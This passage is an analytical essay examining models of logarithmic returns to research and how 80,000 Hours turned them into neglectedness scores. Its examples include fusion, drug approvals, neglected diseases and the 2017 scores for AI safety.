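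Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, calls the models of difficulty "quite crude but easy to work with" and presents them as a starting point for rough estimates. Cotton-Barratt thinks the modelling assumptions usually introduce an error of no more than two- or threefold. That seems reasonable for fusion, but it doesn't cover errors in B or p, which could easily be larger. The guide also describes how Max Dalton applied the models early on to vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases. Dalton's figures suggested that carefully targeted research could do more good per dollar than the best direct health programmes.

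### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The value formula has three parts. B measures how much good a solution would do (scale), 1/R measures how little others are spending (neglectedness), and p/ln(y/z) measures how much extra work helps to solve the problem (tractability, also called solvability).

Cotton-Barratt first found this pattern in a simpler case, where a single funder can spend a dollar on research now or save it and spend it a year later. If z is the total spent so far and B is the annual benefit of a solution, spending the dollar now has a k/z chance of bringing a year's benefit, so it is worth kB/z, where k is a constant like α. Saving the dollar earns interest at a rate i. The funder should therefore keep spending until the total reaches kB/i. With 3% interest and k at 1/15, which is roughly a 50% chance of success within a 1,000-fold increase in effort, that total is about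 twice the annual benefit.

The value is lower here than for the outside donor, because the funder would spend the dollar on research anyway and is choosing only when. An outside donor adds a dollar that would otherwise never have reached the problem, and gets the benefit of every later year in which total spending is higher.

Cotton-Barratt didn't set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and treats the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. This evidence seems fairly weak, since the framework is true by definition. The model's assumption of a flat box does add a reason for the value of extra work to be proportional to neglectedness.

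It also gives tractability a number, which the informal framework lacked. Cotton-Barratt divides k into three components:

k = θ·p/ln(y/z)

Here θ corrects for problems that the box describes badly, such as sending people to other stars, which nobody could do soon. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero. Either θ or p can reduce tractability to almost nothing.

The remaining component, 1/ln(y/z), varies little. The logarithm is 2.3 if y is ten times the effort so far, and 13.8 if y is a million times the effort so far. A problem that might need 100,000 times as much work as another is therefore still a sixth as tractable, provided that both might also turn out to be easy. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness, and considers this fortunate because guesses about how much work remains are unreliable.

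The proviso matters because the logarithm does not shrink disagreements about p, the chance that a problem can ever be solved. Someone who puts p at 1% should rate the problem's tractability 50 times lower than a colleague who puts it at 50%. The claim that tractability varies little is therefore reasonable only if it excludes problems that may be impossible or far out of reach.

### When more is known about the difficulty

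Cotton-Barratt describes several situations in which the box is wrong because people know too much about the problem's difficulty. For example, a project might combine an unpredictable task with routine work that is certain to take 1,000 units. The first 999 units can't produce a solution, and much of the probability may lie just above 1,000. Returns might look logarithmic only well beyond that point.

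The problem might instead have a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units of effort, with some hope of finding a shortcut. Returns are then roughly logarithmic while people look for the shortcut, but the chance of success rises sharply near 100,000 units. A unit of effort close to that point is worth much more than 1/z implies.

People can also often see that success isn't close. Nobody thinks that another $100 spent on fusion today will produce a reactor today, even though the box gives this a small chance. Cotton-Barratt replies that such a region affects the value of research much less than it affects the immediate chance of success, because money spent today can bring forward a solution that arrives decades later.

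This reply works if the visible distance is short compared with past effort. If fusion can't succeed until cumulative spending has doubled, with the other inputs unchanged, the $22 falls to about $13. If success requires a tenfold increase, it falls to about $4. People later applied models of this kind to AI safety, a young field that could easily be that far from a solution. In that case, the box would make it look much too attractive.

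The value formula uses the current p, the chance that the problem is solvable at all, which should fall as attempts fail. If p started at 50%, and the effort so far would have had a 50% chance of solving a solvable problem, then p is down to 33% if the problem is still unsolved.

### Best guesses of difficulty

Using the box also avoids the mistake of reasoning from a single best guess of D. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) considers problems that must be solved by a deadline. Suppose the rest of the world will put in 1,000 researcher-years by then, and a new campaign would raise this to 2,000. If the best guess of D is 1,500, the campaign appears to turn failure into success. If D is instead spread over the box from 10 to 100,000, the chance that the campaign does so is ln 2/ln 10,000, or 7.5%, so relying on the best guess exaggerates the campaign's value 13-fold.

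In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt agreed with the warning but pointed out that the mistake can go the other way. If the best guess were 5,000, the campaign would look worthless, although its chance of making the difference would still be 7.5%. Cotton-Barratt also objected that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem usually affects when a solution arrives, not whether it ever does. The main exception is when a solution is needed by a particular time, and finm replied that the post assumed this case.

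A solution that arrives after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent is worth nothing, so the fusion formula, which assumes a steady annual benefit, doesn't apply directly. One would instead need to estimate the chance that extra work produces a solution before the catastrophe. If the date of the catastrophe is very uncertain, though, the value of speeding up the work again varies smoothly with how much sooner the solution arrives.

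finm raises another problem, which affects any attempt to multiply separate estimates of the three factors. Imagine a box containing one of two puzzles, with equal probability. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is really worth about $1. If the versions of a problem that matter most are also the hardest, multiplying an average B by an average p has the same fault.

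### Bad approaches and hard problems

Cotton-Barratt's z counts all past work equally, so a hundred researcher-years on one idea and ten researcher-years on each of ten ideas give the same answer. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) has a model that distinguishes these cases. A solver can spend resources to think of a new approach, which may be valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easier. When an attempt fails, the solver doesn't know whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

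If the solver knows the difficulty, the best strategy is to work on each approach for a fixed time and then abandon it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, it is worth returning to earlier approaches. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides the effort between both until 2.25 before trying a third. Failure on the second approach suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the earlier failure weaker evidence against the first approach. The solver therefore becomes more confident that the first approach was valid.

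Wu also finds that if hard problems are slow to solve but not impossible, a solver may never stop trying new approaches. After enough failure, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's view of that difficulty moves back towards its starting point. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops trying new approaches.

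Wu studies how to divide effort within a problem and doesn't compare the value of different problems, but the model has consequences for the argument from crowding. In a case with known difficulty, each new approach might have a 20% chance of being valid, and each researcher-year on a valid approach a 10% chance of success. The first researcher-year then has a 2% chance of success. After 50 failed researcher-years on the same approach, one more has a chance of about 0.013%. But a newcomer who starts a different approach still has a 2% chance, so past effort has crowded the old approach without making the problem less promising.

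Uncertainty about difficulty restores some of the penalty for crowding, since failure makes the whole problem look harder. With only two levels of difficulty, however, the chance of success on a new approach can't fall below its value for a hard problem, whereas 1/z keeps falling towards zero. The chance would fall roughly as 1/z only if the possible difficulties extended over many orders of magnitude, as Cotton-Barratt assumes. The penalty would also return if approaches differed and researchers tried the most promising ones first. Wu discusses such differences but leaves a full treatment to later work.

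Extra funding may not go to new approaches. Wu considers an investor who offers an entrepreneur a fixed share of any reward, while the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of thinking of new approaches. The entrepreneur then stays with each approach for too long and tries too few. If researchers face similar incentives, the value of adding a researcher depends on what that person would work on, which can't be inferred from the total effort so far.

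## The Oxford argument that whole fields give logarithmic returns

In hindsight, progress on a single problem looks like a step from failure to success. Most research fields contain many problems, however, and hundreds of these small steps may add up to a smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt argues that this curve should be roughly logarithmic, and that it should appear in the historical record as well as in people's expectations.

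Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns. It applies to any "area of endeavour" with many dissimilar, one-off problems, which could include lobbying for a range of policy changes or improving an industry's products. The argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are on average worth the same as easy ones. It also assumes that no discovery is worth far more than the next most valuable one. If one is, Cotton-Barratt suggests going back to the single-problem model.

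### Why each doubling adds the same amount

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first group takes 10 researcher-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Since difficulty is unrelated to benefit, each group is worth about the same. So each tenfold increase in effort brings about the same amount of progress, and each doubling brings a smaller amount that also stays constant.

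For a smooth spread of difficulties, let D₀ be the difficulty of the easiest problem and m the number of problems per unit of ln D. Solving everything up to difficulty D takes R = m(D − D₀) units of effort and solves m·ln(D/D₀) problems. Eliminating D gives

problems solved = m·ln(1 + R/(m·D₀))

Once R is much larger than m·D₀, the 1 hardly matters and the curve is logarithmic.

Researchers who also knew the benefits would start with the problems that had the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If difficulties vary much more than benefits, these ratios also span several orders of magnitude, and the same reasoning applies, though returns may be logarithmic over a different range. Researchers who knew neither the benefits nor the difficulties would work on all the problems at once, with equal resources for each. They would also finish the easiest first, but much of their effort would have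 gone into problems they hadn't finished. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to fall between full knowledge and none.

The result depends heavily on each order of magnitude of difficulty containing about the same number of problems. If each contained ten times as many as the one below, and researchers solved the easiest problems first, progress would grow with the square root of effort. It would also do so if problems were spread evenly across orders of magnitude but one a hundred times as hard brought ten times the benefit. Cotton-Barratt considers the assumptions reasonable for many fields, but acknowledges that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits, which would make returns diminish faster than logarithmically.

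*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an EA Forum post about the value of thinking longer, objects that the usual explanation, that researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first, largely assumes its conclusion. It also describes a case where returns are worse than logarithmic. If every line of inquiry takes the same effort but each is worth half as much as the last, the first ten produce 99.9% of the total value. Logarithmic returns therefore require that problems vary much more in difficulty than in benefit, not just that they vary enormously.

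### A field with 100 problems

Cotton-Barratt tried the argument in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of effort and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units and the whole field about 2,600. Because the benefits are equal, starting with the easiest is also starting with the best ratio. The number of problems solved then grows as follows:

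| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Added by the doubling | Solved, all in parallel | Added by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | – | 0 | – |
| 50 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 36 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| 400 | 62 | 13 | 33 | 17 |
| 800 | 76 | 14 | 51 | 18 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 14 | 73 | 22 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 27 |

If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort between 100 and 1,600 units solves 13 or 14 more problems, as the logarithmic rule predicts. If they work on problems in parallel, later doublings achieve more than earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt compares the marginal value of effort at 1,000 and 2,000 units. It halves under the logarithmic rule but falls only by a factor of about 1.4 under parallel work.

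The difference arises because the field is running out of problems. The effort is split among 42 unsolved problems after 1,000 units and 19 after 2,000, so each gets a larger share, which partly makes up for its difficulty. With 200 problems instead of 100, the fall is a factor of 1.9, close to the rule.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, because more work in a field usually increases the number of questions people ask. An exception might be the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end. This reply is sensible, but it conflicts with the model, which starts with a fixed list of problems. If research keeps adding new problems, some of them will be easy, and returns would diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies.

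### The beginning of a field

The logarithmic rule fails at the end of a field because no problems are left to solve, and at the beginning because no problem is easier than the easiest one. After 10 units of effort in the example, the rule implies that the next unit will solve about two problems, although even the easiest takes a whole unit. The next unit actually solves about 0.7 problems if researchers take the easiest first. If they work on the problems in parallel, it solves none, because they don't solve anything until total effort reaches 100 units.

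How long this early stage lasts depends on m·D₀, which is about 20 units here. Estimating m·D₀ for a new field like AI safety would require knowing how much work the easiest useful problems take and how many problems of similar difficulty there are. Using k/R without these estimates assumes that the early stage is already over.

Tests of an older version of the law provide some historical evidence about early stages. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" in the 1978 book *Scientific Progress* and returned to it in *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications* (1997). In Rescher's version, which is mainly about quality, the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of total scientific output, while the number of more routine results grows faster. Science therefore needs exponentially more effort to keep producing first-rate results at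 a constant rate. Cotton-Barratt's essay on the theory doesn't mention Rescher and derives its logarithm from the difficulty of problems instead.

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), Wagner-Döbler tested the principle with publication data from 19th-century mathematics and physics. The data confirmed it except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Higher-quality results grew more slowly, as Rescher had predicted. But the relation between the logarithm of manpower and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly instead of staying linear, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science progresses in cycles. The answer again depends on what one counts, since new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns.

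Cotton-Barratt's model roughly predicts the exception for early phases. In the example with 100 problems, raising effort from 20 units to 400 increases the number solved from 14 to 62 if the easiest are solved first. Effort grows by a factor of 20 and the number solved by a factor of 4.4, which is close to the square root of 20 (about 4.5).

An early phase of square-root returns would shrink a young field's advantage from being uncrowded, but not remove it. In the invented comparison of AI safety with cancer research, for example, a hundredfold difference in past effort would change marginal progress only tenfold.

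Two disciplines in one century are not much evidence, and counting contributors is a crude way to measure the good that research does.

### Drugs and experience curves

Cotton-Barratt regards the theory and the evidence as complementary, each giving people more confidence in the rule. The companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns*, draws its evidence from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research.

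Experience curves usually show the cost of a product falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, a $100 product falls to $80 and then to $64. Returns are logarithmic when measured as percentage savings, but they diminish faster when measured in dollars, because the saving shrinks from $20 to $16. The input is also production rather than research spending, and manufacturers learn things from production that they might not learn from funded research. Quality of life is an even weaker test of research returns, because so much else affects it.

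Drug approvals are a better test. If cumulative spending grows at a steady percentage rate, logarithmic returns imply the same number of new drugs every year. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved around 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010. Approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry R&D fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

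A hundredfold fall over 60 years means that approvals per dollar halved about every nine years. At 25 approvals a year, each doubling of spending therefore added around 225 drugs, whether it came early or late, which fits the rule very well. Other measures fit less well. Medical Xpress' *Return on investment slipping in biomedical research, study says* (2015) describes a Johns Hopkins study in which the number of scientists rose more than ninefold from 1965, while new drug approvals rose a little more than twofold. Under the rule, steady growth in effort wouldn't have raised approvals at all.

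Since about 2010, yearly drug approvals have roughly doubled, and approvals per dollar have risen modestly instead of continuing to fall. Scannell links this partly to a greater focus on rare diseases. Genetic methods can now identify patients who share a simple defect, and researchers can build better laboratory models of such diseases. But the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen, so doubling approvals may not have doubled the health benefits. Approval counts also exclude new uses for old drugs.

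An altruist would care about health benefits, which seem to break one of the law's assumptions. Cotton-Barratt's model excludes fields where one discovery is much larger than the next. But Scannell points out that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 allowed billions of people to return to normal life, while most new drugs offer only marginal gains. Drug approvals could therefore follow a smooth curve even if their health benefits were very uneven.

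The reasons drug research became less productive matter too. Over 90% of US prescriptions are now for generic drugs, up from about a third in 1994. New drugs have to compete with these cheap, effective older ones, so companies move to diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where research has been less successful. This looks a lot like solving the easiest problems first. However, Scannell sees no shortage of possible chemical compounds or unexploited drug targets. He thinks a major constraint is the lack of laboratory models that predict what will work in patients. Researchers who built better models might get much better returns than the industry's past spending suggests.

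In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell also blames regulators, who have become more cautious since 1962, and a habit of responding to problems by adding money and people. This last explanation shows that a good fit to a logarithmic curve proves little. If companies had raised their budgets exponentially and the extra money had achieved nothing, the same steady flow of drugs would still have produced that curve.

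### The first estimates, in medicine

The rule was in use before Cotton-Barratt had published the arguments for it. He was director of research at Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities. In August 2014, the organisation published *How valuable is medical research?*, in which Max Dalton explained a rough estimate based on Cotton-Barratt's "research in preparation".

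The estimate values all the resources that go into medical research at $600 billion a year. Actual spending was about $270 billion, but doubling the money wouldn't double the number of talented researchers, so the larger figure also counts talent and help from other fields. It supposes that a year of research adds 0.05 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life in full health) to the lifetime of each person who benefits. With 3 billion beneficiaries, of whom one in 70 dies each year, that comes to about 2 million QALYs a year:

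0.05 × 3,000,000,000/70 ≈ 2 million

These gains last, but other researchers would eventually have made the same discoveries. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar adds k/R to medical progress, and R keeps growing as others spend more. If R grows by 3% a year, the dollar's contribution shrinks by 3% a year, and its total benefit is about 33 (1/0.03) times the first year's. The $600 billion then produces around 70 million QALYs, at about $8,500 each. Cotton-Barratt's rough 90% interval is $2,000 to $36,000 per QALY.

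Giving What We Can concluded that rich countries were underinvesting in medical research, since Britain's National Health Service would typically pay up to about $50,000 per QALY for treatment. But medical research as a whole looked less effective than the best direct programmes, such as providing bed nets.

The choice of a logarithmic curve has surprisingly little effect on the medical estimate. The estimate starts from what medical research was thought to achieve at its current size, so the curve only determines how quickly the benefit fades. With square-root returns, the benefit would fade at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, which would halve the cost to a little over $4,000 per QALY. A comparison between a large field and a tiny one depends much more on the curve. The weakest inputs in the medical estimate are the guesses about health gains, which range from 0.15 to 1.5 QALYs per person per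 decade.

Dalton then looked at diseases that mainly affect poor countries, using the model of a single problem instead of the field-level law. The estimates were in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For neglected diseases as a whole, the median estimate was 13.9 DALYs prevented per $1,000 of research, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 130. Giving What We Can's figure for its top charities was about 20.

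The estimates for individual diseases varied enormously, from 0.058 DALYs per $1,000 for leprosy to 121 for diarrhoeal diseases. Dalton's figures for some of the most promising ones are:

| Disease | DALYs lost per year | Research spending per year | DALYs lost per $1,000 spent | Estimated DALYs prevented per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 89 million | $127 million | 700 | 121 |
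| Salmonella infections | 4.8 million | $11 million | 440 | 74 |
| Three intestinal worm infections | about 5 million | $16 million | 310 | 49 to 63 |

The last column is always around a sixth of the one before it. In these cases the ranking depends almost entirely on the burden of disease divided by current research spending, which Dalton took from surveys. The one-sixth ratio reflects assumptions about how hard the research is and how it responds to money. For example, Dalton found little data on how much extra funding would increase research, and assumed that a 10% rise in funding would produce about 3.5% more research.

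The model also assumes that research is what will eventually eliminate each disease. Dalton gives the example of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease that already has cheap treatments. If those treatments eliminated it ten years before a vaccine was ready, getting the vaccine two years sooner would achieve almost nothing. But in the model, the research would still count as preventing two years of the disease's entire worldwide burden.

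Dalton thought the results made a strong case for investigating in more detail, but not for changing priorities immediately. The analysis had taken about two weeks of Dalton's time and half a week of Cotton-Barratt's. *New UK aid strategy*, an EA Forum post, later used the figure of about 14 DALYs per $1,000 to argue for spending more British aid on research into neglected diseases. It compared this with a benchmark of 0.6 DALYs for ordinary aid spending, which makes research look about 23 times as effective. Dalton had instead compared research with the best charities and found it slightly less effective. Because the estimate relied on strong assumptions about returns, the post used it as confirming evidence and not as sufficient evidence on its own.

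## How 80,000 Hours turned diminishing returns into a neglectedness score

Dalton could start from published data on the burden of each disease and on research spending. Someone choosing between AI safety, factory farming and criminal justice reform has much less data to work with. 80,000 Hours considers ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis extremely hard for political advocacy, original research, and any field without well-studied interventions. It therefore created a scoring system that people can apply to almost any problem.

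### From ratings to ratios

In the early version, *Which cause is most effective?*, 80,000 Hours staff rated eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", without using a formula. AI came under global catastrophic risks, along with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear weapons. That group scored 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness, while global health scored 2, 5 and 3.

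80,000 Hours warned that these numbers "do not correspond to any scale", and the list wasn't ordered by total score. Research policy, with 9.5, came above factory farming and global health, which had 10 each. 80,000 Hours argued that catastrophic risks were uncrowded because society undervalues future generations and top foundations spent only 0.1% of their resources on such risks. Crowding already counted against a cause, but nobody had said how much worse a 3 was than a 5.

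By 2016 the ratings had become multiples. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that 80,000 Hours then rated AI risk, its top area, as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, its lowest. But solvability was still a qualitative score, so it was unclear what the combined number measured. The current framework, which dates mostly from 2017, fixed this by defining solvability as the share of a problem that doubling the effort would solve, so that all three factors had units.

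### Adding up the points

Some problems receive far more money than others. For example, 80,000 Hours says global health receives about $300 billion a year, while factory farming receives under $100 million. To keep the numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours uses scales on which two points represent a factor of ten, and one point a factor of about 3.2. People can then add scores instead of multiplying the underlying quantities.

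This use of logarithms is only a convenient notation, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, and would work equally well if research had constant returns. That research has logarithmic returns is a separate assumption.

The main columns of the published tables are:

| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Scale: healthy years of life saved per year if solved | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Neglectedness: annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
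|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | 1 | $100,000 | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | 10 | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | 100 | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | 1,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | 100,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
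| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | 1 million | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Suppose that solving a problem would reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, that 100 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. It scores 16 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 28. 80,000 Hours converts 28 points into a 0.001% cut in existential risk for each extra person. The same figure comes from multiplying the quantities directly. One more person raises the effort of a field of 100 by 1%, so

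10% × 1% × 1% = 0.001%

If 1,000 people already work on the problem, neglectedness falls to 6 and the total to 26. An extra person then cuts the risk by 0.0001%, a tenth as much.

The second calculation assumes logarithmic returns, because it keeps solvability at 4 even though the field has grown tenfold. If progress grew with the square root of effort, doubling a field of 1,000 would solve 3.2 times as much of the problem as doubling a field of 100. Solvability would then rise by one point, and the total would fall by one point instead of two. If returns didn't diminish at all, solvability would rise by two points and the total would stay at 28.

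An assessor can make these adjustments and still use the tables. But 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and the solvability table doesn't mention the size of the field. An assessor will probably look up the spending, choose 1% or 10% from a general impression of how hard the problem is, and so apply the logarithmic rule without deciding to.

The definition of solvability also varies slightly. 80,000 Hours' written definition is the share of the *remaining* problem that a doubling would solve, whereas its scoring table uses the share of the whole problem, as defined under scale. At 10% per doubling, ten doublings would finish the problem under the table's definition but leave 35% of it under the written one. The written definition is more sensible, because the total solved can never pass 100%. The choice makes almost no difference for a problem as hard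 as AI safety was thought to be. At 1% per doubling, both definitions leave about 90% of the problem after ten doublings.

The scale column also contains exchange rates between different kinds of good. A 0.1% cut in extinction risk gets the same score as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, for example by curing cancer. 80,000 Hours describes these rates as its own judgement calls, which it doesn't fully explain, and says they are very sensitive to values. Someone who thought a cut in extinction risk was worth a tenth as much would take two points off the score of every extinction risk, the same effect as a tenfold difference in crowding.

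### The 2017 scores for AI risk

When 80,000 Hours released a profile of AI risk in April 2016, it put total funding for this research at "well under $10 million a year", in 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). The 2017 profile, by Robert Wiblin, gave three scores:

| Factor | Score | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1% to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
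| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of annual funding |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

A scale score of 15 corresponds to a risk of 3.2%, the logarithmic midpoint of the stated range. The total score is 27, so by the conversion above, one more person would cut the risk by about 0.0003%, or one part in 300,000. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on such absolute figures and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

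The neglectedness score has the firmest basis. Wiblin put spending at $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, and estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on the problem. The 1% figure for solvability has no such support. Elsewhere in the profile, Wiblin says it is unknown whether progress will be fast or slow. A solvability of 0.1% or 10% would have been hard to rule out, and either would have changed the total by two points.

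The shape of returns matters more when the fields being compared differ more in size. Wiblin reports that biomedical research received 26,000 times as much money as AI safety. Under the logarithmic rule, with equal solvability per doubling, this gives AI safety an advantage of almost nine points, though the published table stops at 0, which would limit the advantage to eight. If both fields followed the same square-root curve, the advantage would be about 160-fold, or 4.4 points.

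Even measuring spending requires some judgement about what to count. 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* (2022) says that AI alignment, the work of keeping AI systems' aims in line with human values, receives under $100 million a year, about 100 times less than preventing pandemics. This implies that around $10 billion a year goes towards pandemic prevention. But a footnote gives Greg Lewis's estimate that only about $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, goes towards reducing the worst biological risks. With that figure, AI alignment would be about ten times more neglected instead of 100, and its lead on the neglectedness score would shrink by two points. 80,000 Hours also makes a two-point mistake in the framework's instructions, where it gives a problem with $10 billion of annual spending a score of 4, although its table gives 2.

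How broadly a problem is defined can also change its score. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, tends to look better than global health as a whole. Dividing a field of 1,000 people into ten specialities of 100 adds two points to the neglectedness score of each. If each speciality covers a tenth of the original problem, its scale score falls by two points, so the changes cancel out. It would be a mistake to combine a speciality's neglectedness score with the scale score of the whole problem.

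### Work that helps by accident

In scoring neglectedness, 80,000 Hours counts only "direct effort", meaning work by people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. Much of the progress on a problem may come from others. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on preventing ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers studying something else. It leaves such work out because it is hard to measure, and says that a lower solvability score will make up for the omission, since doubling a small part of the useful work won't solve as much of the problem.

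This correction is reasonable for a single field at a single time, but it conflicts with treating solvability as constant. Suppose a problem receives 10 units of direct work and 90 units of useful work from elsewhere, and returns to the total are logarithmic. Doubling the direct work raises the total from 100 to 110, which achieves about 14% of what doubling the total would. The next doubling of direct work raises the total from 110 to 130 and achieves 24%. Returns to direct work are therefore close to constant while outsiders do most of the useful work, so a field with a tenth of the direct staff has almost no advantage from being smaller.

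According to Wiblin's figures, people in 2017 were spending over 100 times as much on speeding up machine intelligence as on making it safe. If even a small part of the work on speeding it up also made AI systems easier to control, the neglectedness score of 8 overstated how much difference a newcomer could make, unless the solvability score of 4 already accounted for this. The profile doesn't show whether the solvability score included such an adjustment.

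### How much the totals count for

A gap of four points between two problems, which stands for a factor of 100, gives 80,000 Hours staff "a reasonable level of confidence", while they treat a gap of three or fewer as a close call. The scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the differences are that large, partly because a very high score may reflect an unnoticed mistake.

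80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* shows how a figure this large can arise. Some issues seem over 100 times bigger than others, and some over 100 times more neglected. Since the biggest issues are often the most neglected, multiplying the two differences gives 10,000. 80,000 Hours suggests acting as if the differences were more like 1,000-fold. This tenfold reduction seems wise, but its size isn't based on data. A two-point error in any of the three scores would change the result by the same factor.

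Individuals are also supposed to add between zero and four points for personal fit. Someone who could become a world leader in global health, but would be a poor fit for AI safety, might therefore choose global health despite a 100-fold difference between the two problems. So even a correct neglectedness score should only partly determine someone's choice of career.

### Which evidence supports which claim

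The tables require returns to diminish, and to do so logarithmically. 80,000 Hours' latest career guide uses different evidence for each. The main text of its chapter *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites the study by Bloom and colleagues as showing diminishing returns in research on crop yields, medicine and semiconductor chips. A few lines later, it states the logarithmic rule in plain terms: if two problems are similar in scale but one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

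80,000 Hours supports the tenfold figure in its notes, where it says that the exact shape of the returns curve is harder to know, but that a logarithmic one "seems most plausible, and is most widely used". It mentions theoretical arguments for this shape and cites Cotton-Barratt's overview of the cost-effectiveness of research. So the guide uses the economists' work only to support the claim that returns diminish, and relies on the Oxford models for the rate. This is a fair use of the evidence, but a reader who skips the notes could easily think that the data on chips and crops had established the tenfold figure.

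The chip data support even the first claim only if progress is measured in doublings of density rather than transistors added. 80,000 Hours also gives an example from outside research. In the 2000s, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa would have cost roughly $300 per life saved, at 2025 prices, whereas the cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000. Organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccination in poor countries, have largely taken the earlier opportunities. This is better evidence than the chip data in one respect, because lives saved per dollar is close to what an altruist wants to know. But the note doesn't give the increase in total spending over the same period, and a tenfold rise in cost would fit the logarithmic rule only if spending had also risen about tenfold.

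80,000 Hours says returns might diminish "even faster, or slightly slower" than logarithmically. Measured in units of output, most of the data from Bloom and colleagues suggest that returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, and sometimes the difference is more than slight.

### When the economists entered the guide

Earlier versions of the guide made the argument without citing the study. In the 2022 *Starter guide*, 80,000 Hours says that the 1,000th person working on an issue will probably drive much less progress than the 10th, but gives no source. The previous edition of the chapter on choosing a problem, *Want to do good?*, dates from 2023, when 80,000 Hours released it in audio. The chapter captions its curve of diminishing returns "it's economics 101", cites neither the economists nor Cotton-Barratt on the shape of the curve, and doesn't mention logarithms.

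The new edition links to web pages archived in January 2026 and advertises a forthcoming book. Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours' founder, discussed the book in May 2026 on the EconTalk episode *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*. 80,000 Hours therefore added the citation of Bloom and colleagues to this chapter between September 2023 and early 2026.

By then the neglectedness score was about a decade old. 80,000 Hours had first written about AI alignment in 2012, and by 2016 it considered AI the most likely cause of the next transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, according to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Staff may have known of the economists' working paper soon after it came out in 2017, but the reasons 80,000 Hours published with its AI scores that year didn't include it. Wiblin argued that because the field was small, "the easiest and most useful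 discoveries are still available".

### Annual budgets and past work

The logarithmic formula divides by cumulative effort, while the neglectedness table uses this year's staff or spending. In the notes to the 2026 chapter, 80,000 Hours explains when each is appropriate. Malaria nets last about two years, so the value of another net depends on how many others people are distributing within the same two years. A malaria vaccine needs to be invented only once, so the value of more research depends on all the research done so far.

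AI safety research seems more like the vaccine, at least where its results last. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that a field's annual spending S has always grown at a rate g. Counting this year, its past effort is

S × (1 + g)/g

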